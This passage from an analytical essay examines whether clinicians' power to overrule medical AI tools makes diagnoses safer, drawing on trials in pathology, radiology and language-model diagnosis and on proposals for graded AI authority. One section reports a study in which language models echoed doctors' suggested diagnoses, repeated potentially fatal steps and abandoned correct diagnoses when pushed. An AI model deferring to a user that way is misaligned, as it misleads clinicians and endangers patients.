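The researchers would record the time spent on each case and report accuracy separately for cases where the tool was right and cases where it was wrong. They would then compare both accuracy figures with those of the unaided group to see whether a remedy had helped clinicians judge when to trust the tool or had only made them trust it less.

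Such a trial would have to be large. Suppose a remedy reduced the share of right answers that clinicians abandon when the tool is wrong from 30% to 20%. In the worked example, their accuracy in those cases would rise from 56% to 64%. To detect this rise reliably, researchers would need about 590 readings per group in which the tool is wrong. If the tool errs in one case in ten, each group would need about 5,900 readings in total, or about 100 from each of 59 radiologists, and somewhat more because one person's readings tend to resemble each other. Adding extra errors would reduce the number of readings needed but could teach participants to distrust the tool.

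The study should also last for months and take place in ordinary clinical work. Of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, only two took place in real clinical settings and only one followed clinicians over time. Hospitals could do this safely by telling radiologists that some scans would be tests, then adding old scans with known diagnoses to their normal lists, so that no current patient's care would depend on the test answers. There is time to run at least a first version before the AI Act's high-risk rules start to apply to medical devices in August 2028.

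## Whether a clinician's final say makes decisions safer

A clinician who rejects most of a tool's wrong answers can still make decisions worse if she also rejects many of its right ones. Article 14 of the AI Act, NHS guidance and California's AB 1979 all protect her power to decide, on the assumption that a person with a tool makes safer decisions than the tool would make alone. A comparison of clinicians with and without a tool can't test this assumption. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, for example, doctors listed the correct diagnosis among their top three in 75% of consultations with AI and 65% without it. This difference shows that the tool helped the doctors, but researchers would need to compare the assisted doctors with the tool alone to find out whether the doctors' involvement improved the results.

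### When an override improves on the tool

If a question has only two possible answers and a clinician overrules the tool, exactly one of them is right. Giving her the final say therefore raises accuracy only if more than half of her overrides are right. In the earlier worked example, clinicians overruled the tool in 128 of 1,000 cases and were right in 56. In the other 72 they rejected a correct answer, so their accuracy was 88.4%, when the tool's alone would have been 90%.

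With the letters from that example, the final say changes accuracy by

$c(1-t)(1-g) - (1-c)\,t\,(1-a)$

The first part is the share of cases in which clinicians keep a right answer when the tool is wrong, and the second is the share in which they reject a useful correction. Here the result is 0.056 − 0.072, a loss of 1.6 percentage points. As the tool improves, it becomes harder for clinicians to improve on its accuracy. If the tool were right 98% of the time, clinicians who are right 80% of the time could prevent at most 16 errors per 1,000 cases, but would have 196 chances to reject a correction. Even if they never gave up a right answer, they would have to accept about 92% of those corrections to match the tool.

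This arithmetic treats all errors as equally serious. A missed cancer usually does more harm than an unnecessary repeat scan, so a radiologist may reasonably order the scan against the software's advice even if such overrides are usually wrong. If she overrules the software to cancel a scan, she needs to be right much more than half the time.

### Doctors and language models

In a 2024 trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues, described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 US physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Those who could consult a language model had a median score of 76%, against 74% for the others, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. One suggested explanation was that the physicians did not know how to prompt the model well.

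Everett and colleagues tried to remove that obstacle in *From Tool to Teammate*. In their trial, 70 physicians took the same kind of test and could paste their cases into the customised model without writing a prompt. Graders who did not know the source of each answer scored it on the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

| Who answered | Average score |
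|---|---|
| Physicians with conventional resources | 75% |
| Physicians who answered first and then saw the AI's analysis | 82% |
| Physicians who could use the AI from the start | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

(The trial's abstract gives 90% for the AI alone.) The physicians clearly did better with the AI, but there is no sign that their input improved on the AI's own answers. A modest effect in either direction is still possible, because the AI's score rests on only 30 answers. On the final diagnosis and next steps, physicians who used the AI from the start scored 8.9 points higher than those who answered before consulting it, as one would expect if the AI was usually better than they were.

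The gap was much wider in a study of treatment planning. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer*, asked 250 physicians to write plans for difficult lung cancer cases. Each plan received a score out of 100 for how fully it met requirements that a panel of senior doctors had set for that patient. Physicians averaged 53 alone, 61 with a tool that retrieved reference material and 66 with an AI assistant. The assistant's own plans, though shorter, scored 19 points higher than those of the physicians who used it.

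Part of that gap may come from the scoring, because a plan earns points for stating a precaution and a doctor may not write down one that she would take anyway. Several of the study's researchers also work for the company that developed the assistant. Still, even with the assistant's help, the physicians left much of what the panel wanted out of their plans.

### The lung pathology trial and its denominators

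The most informative figures come from *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Eight pathologists at Nanfang Hospital in China each diagnosed 658 cases from digital slides with and without the tool's prediction, four weeks apart, producing 5,264 pairs of diagnoses. Accuracy was 83.2% without the tool and 91.7% with it, and all eight pathologists improved. Junior pathologists gained 12.5 percentage points and senior ones 4.4.

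The tool was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 assisted diagnoses. In 12 of them, a pathologist who had been right without the tool adopted its wrong answer. Whether 12 is a small number depends on what one divides it by:

| Question | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| How often did adopting an error do harm, across all diagnoses? | 12 of 5,264 | 0.2% |
| How often did it do harm when the tool was wrong? | 12 of 120 | 10% |
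| How often did the final diagnosis match the tool's error? | 93 of 120 | 77.5% |
| How often did pathologists give up a right answer when the tool was wrong? | 12 of at most 39 | At least 31% |

The 0.2% figure helps a hospital estimate how much harm to expect overall. It is low mainly because the tool was seldom wrong, so it is a poor measure of how well the pathologists guarded against errors. The 77.5% figure overstates how often they deferred to the tool, because in 81 of those 93 diagnoses the pathologist had also been wrong unaided. That leaves at most 39 of the 120 diagnoses in which a pathologist had been right unaided. Pathologists switched to the tool's wrong answer in 12 of these, or at least 31%, which is close to the third of right answers that Chanda's physicians gave up. Some of the 12 changes may have been ordinary inconsistency, since pathologists also went from right to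 wrong in 20 diagnoses without adopting an error from the tool.

These counts also show that the tool tended to fail on the same slides as the pathologists, which limits how many of its errors a human check can catch. Without the tool, the pathologists got 83% of all diagnoses right, but no more than a third of those the tool got wrong.

In the trial, the tool alone was right in 97.7% of diagnoses, six percentage points more than the pathologists who used it. When their diagnosis differed from the tool's, the pathologists were right 26 times and wrong roughly 350 times. On these slides, accepting the tool's answer every time would have led to fewer errors.

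That result may not hold elsewhere, because the hospital had supplied slides for the tool's training and the trial's slides were therefore similar to ones it had learned from. Guo and colleagues also tested the tool on a task outside the trial, predicting whether cancer had spread to the lymph nodes. Its AUC fell from 0.975 on stored cases to 0.849 on new patients. Pathologists' power to overrule the tool would probably matter more in such cases.

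### Microsoft's study in *Science*

Microsoft published a more widely reported comparison in *Science* on 22 October 2026. Its system, MAI-DxO, coordinates language models so that they work through a case like a panel of doctors. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the results:

| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% with reference materials, 22% without |
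| More typical emergency department cases | 80% | 47% |

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier version of the study, explains the method. The diagnostician, whether a doctor or the AI, starts with little information, asks for more by questioning the patient or ordering tests, and settles on a diagnosis when ready. A separate language model holds the case file and reveals only what those questions and tests would have uncovered. This resembles a doctor's work more closely than an exam question that supplies all the relevant facts at once does.

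The simulation still leaves out much of that work. The physicians did not have to calm a frightened patient, notice that he was short of breath or guess that he was playing down how much he drank. The journal's cases all have a diagnosis worth publishing, whereas many patients in a clinic have nothing seriously wrong. The study did not measure treatment or patients' health. The physicians worked individually, though a hospital would usually bring in specialists for cases this hard.

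The study's main limitation on the question of the final say is that it compares AI with physicians, not with physicians using AI. If doctors using MAI-DxO had scored 90%, their involvement would be valuable, but if they had scored 70%, it would be depriving patients of correct diagnoses. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which patients will talk to the system, but EconoTimes reports that it will again compare the system's assessments with physicians' independent ones.

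Another study in *Science*, published in April, tested an early version of OpenAI's o1 model on real hospital records. The model outperformed practising physicians at diagnosing emergency patients from the written notes alone, according to Smithsonian Magazine. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) adds that researchers graded its diagnoses at three points between triage and admission. The result weakens the objection that AI does well only on tidy teaching cases. However, nurses and doctors had written the notes, so the model depended on what they had asked, seen and chosen to record.

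### How doctors steer the tool

Doctors can also influence the tool. If a doctor types her suspicions into a language model, it may return them as if it had reached them independently. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested eight models at 21 settings on 61 published cases. Each model first analysed a case without a doctor's input. It then received the same case with a simulated doctor's list of diagnoses and next steps, and an instruction to still carry out its own analysis.

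The models named the correct diagnosis more often when an expert's list included it, by an average of 20.4 percentage points, though partly because they copied it. They named it less often when the list omitted it, by an average of 5.4 points. In that case, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro's barely fell.

The misleading lists also contained next steps that clinicians had rated for potential harm. In 20 runs of each case, GPT-4o repeated 78% of the potentially fatal steps at least once, compared with 11% for Gemini 3 Pro at its high reasoning setting. Models that resisted bad arguments often resisted good ones too. GPT-4o abandoned a correct diagnosis 97% of the time when the simulated doctor argued for a plausible wrong one. GPT-5's reasoning versions did so 6% to 7% of the time, but they accepted only about 27% of valid corrections.

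Real doctors' answers appear to have the same effect. Everett and colleagues noticed that their customised model's analysis, which was meant to be independent, seemed to draw on the doctors' answers. Lopez and colleagues then ran GPT-4o on data from that trial. The share of analyses that included at least three of the doctor's diagnoses rose from 8% to 79% when the model was given the doctor's list.

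A doctor who tells the model her hunch and receives agreement may therefore mistake a repetition of her own view for a second opinion. She can avoid this by asking for the model's analysis before giving her own. In the three models that Lopez and colleagues tested, telling the model that the doctor was unsure of her reasoning also recovered most of the lost accuracy. Newer models may be less easily swayed by a doctor's hunch. The problem does not arise with the lung software, because it receives only the scan.

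### Whether regular use erodes skill

The value of a final say also depends on whether doctors can still do the task unaided. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after they introduced AI to highlight growths in the bowel. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

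Critics pointed out that the study was not randomised and that other things had changed. The centres were busier in the second period, with 1,382 colonoscopies including those with AI, so doctors may have been more tired or hurried. The patients may also have differed. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients in the second period, below the earlier rate without it. This suggests lost skill was not the only cause of the decline. Three months is also a short time for such experienced doctors to lose much skill.

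The study gives reason to measure clinicians' skill but does not yet prove that AI erodes it. If AI does erode skill, trials that last an afternoon will overstate how much a clinician's final say improves safety after several years. A radiologist who has grown used to the software's marks may still have the authority to overrule it, but no longer read scans well enough without them to know when she should.

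### Grading tools by delegated authority

Laws tend to treat the final say as something that a clinician either has or lacks. In November 2026, Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, proposed grading AI by how much authority it has to act. The examples here apply the five levels to the former smoker's care:

| Level | What the tool may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A0, informational support | Provide information | Show the guideline on lung nodules |
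| A1, advisory decision support | Recommend an action | Suggest a repeat scan in three months |
| A2, human-confirmed execution | Prepare an action that a person must approve for that patient | Fill in the order for the scan |
| A3, bounded delegated action | Act within set limits without approval for each patient | Order the scan itself |
| A4, adaptive autonomous management | Manage care over time and adapt it | Plan and revise several years of follow-up |

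The most important boundary is between A2 and A3, where a person stops approving each action. Liu would grade each task separately instead of giving the whole product one level, so the lung software could order repeat scans at A3 but only recommend biopsies at A1. A hospital would keep a record of what the tool may do and under what conditions, similar to a clinician's scope of practice. It would also need a "safety case" that justified this authority with evidence from where the tool is used. If the conditions no longer held, the hospital would reduce or suspend the tool's authority.

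This scheme is more useful than a general demand for a human in the loop, because it requires more evidence as a tool gains authority. But it does not set how much evidence is enough, and nobody has yet tested whether hospitals would classify the same tool the same way.

Utah is trying something similar. On 5 October 2026, a state-approved pilot began letting an AI from Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, as Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. In Liu's terms, the AI moves from A2 to A3 after the first 100 patients.

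Acne is a sensible place to start because most mistakes will be minor and reversible. A few hundred patients would be too few to establish safety where mistakes could be dangerous. If the physician found no serious errors in the first 100 patients, the true rate of serious errors could plausibly be as high as 3%. If there were none in 500, it could be as high as about 0.6%. These figures assume that the physician catches every error, which the pathology trial gives little reason to expect.

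### Arguments over keeping the final say

A doctor's final say can be worth keeping even if a tool is more accurate on average. Tests measure the tool's accuracy only on the kinds of cases they include, and its worst failures may come in conditions that weren't tested, such as after a software update or with a new scanner. Such a fault affects every patient the tool is used on until someone notices it, whereas a mistake that one radiologist keeps making affects only her own patients. A radiologist may also have information that the tool lacks, such as what an old scan showed. Even when the diagnosis is correct, someone still has to discuss with the patient what to do about it. A former smoker, for example, may prefer a small risk of cancer to having a needle put into his lung.

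This argument depends on clinicians noticing the failures, and the evidence that they do is mixed. The pathologists in Guo's study reached the right diagnosis in only 26 of the 120 cases where the tool was wrong. When the University of Michigan's hospital stopped using Epic's sepsis alarm in 2020, the hospital's power to switch the tool off, rather than a doctor's power to reject one alert, protected patients. The danger of a widespread fault may therefore be a better reason to monitor tools and be able to switch them off than to require a clinician to sign every result.

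Opponents can point to the pathology trial, where pathologists turned about 13 of the tool's right answers into wrong diagnoses for every tool error they avoided. A hospital that knew this and still let pathologists overrule the tool freely would be choosing more misdiagnoses. Reviewing every result also takes time from patients whom only a doctor can help. And if the doctor almost always agrees with the tool, her signature may reassure patients without protecting them. Opponents would have doctors concentrate on uncertain results, unusual patients and random checks.

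The case against letting clinicians freely override a tool is strong only where someone has measured how well both the tool and its users perform the task in question. Epic's sepsis alarm performed far worse in Michigan than the company's figures had suggested, and a hospital that had given it the final say because of those figures would have missed most cases of sepsis. For a narrow task such as classifying slides, where local results are good, the argument against free overrides is already stronger than the argument for them. It is much weaker for choosing a treatment, because no score measures what the patient wants.

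### Evidence from real care

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) is the largest study of overrides in practice. It follows nearly 400 radiologists and more than 100,000 scans in a hospital system that was introducing software to detect pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Radiologists at first rejected 30% of the clots that the software flagged, but by the second year they rejected 12%. Some radiologists rejected half of its findings, while others accepted nearly all. Each radiologist's monthly workload almost doubled, while the speed of diagnosis and patients' death rate stayed about the same.

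The fall from 30% to 12% could mean that radiologists had learned to trust a good tool, or that they had stopped checking it. Researchers would need to know whether the radiologists or the software had been right to tell which. Follow-up scans provide only weak evidence. When radiologists diagnosed a clot that the software had not found, 54% of follow-up scans within 30 days showed no clot, according to both the radiologist and the software. The first diagnosis may have been wrong, or treatment may have dissolved the clot. The steady death rate is reassuring, but most patients would survive an occasional misreading, so there could have been many errors without a rise in deaths.

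A hospital could get a clearer answer by recording every override and checking it against the eventual diagnosis. It could leave out cases in which the radiologist and the software agree, because her final say changes nothing there. If 60% of overrides were right, researchers would need about 200 of them to show reliably that the true share was more than half. At a hospital where radiologists overrule the lung software on one scan in 20, that would take about 4,000 scans. Lung screening suits this design because patients return for further scans, which usually reveal whether a spot was cancer. The researchers should report overrides that add tests separately from those that cancel them, because mistakes in the two groups cause different harm.

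An audit of overrides can't show how a tool would perform if nobody reviewed its results, or whether a doctor's attention prevents rare disasters. To find out, hospitals would have to randomly assign low-risk results either to be released without a doctor's approval, with checks on a sample, or to go to a doctor for approval. Utah could do this with its acne patients by randomly choosing whose prescriptions a physician reviews beforehand, and by publishing how often the physician changes a prescription and how the patients fare. The trials should run through at least one major software update, when faults are most likely to appear. They should also have doctors read some cases without the tool every few months, to test whether they can still judge its results themselves.
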